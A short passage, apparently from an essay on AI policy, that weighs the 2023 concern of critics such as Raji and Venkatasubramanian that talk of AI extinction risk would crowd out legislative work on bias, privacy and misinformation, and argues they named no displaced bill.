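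The critics of 2023 worried about a different harm, which could happen even if no safety law passed. Raji and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, feared that talk of extinction would push out work on bias, privacy and misinformation. Venkatasubramanian told Politico that Congress gets "one shot" at a technology before it loses interest. To show that the money caused this harm, they would need a bill on those subjects that was likely to pass until legislators dropped it to work on extinction risk, and they didn't name one. Congress had also failed for years to pass a general privacy law before Horizon existed.
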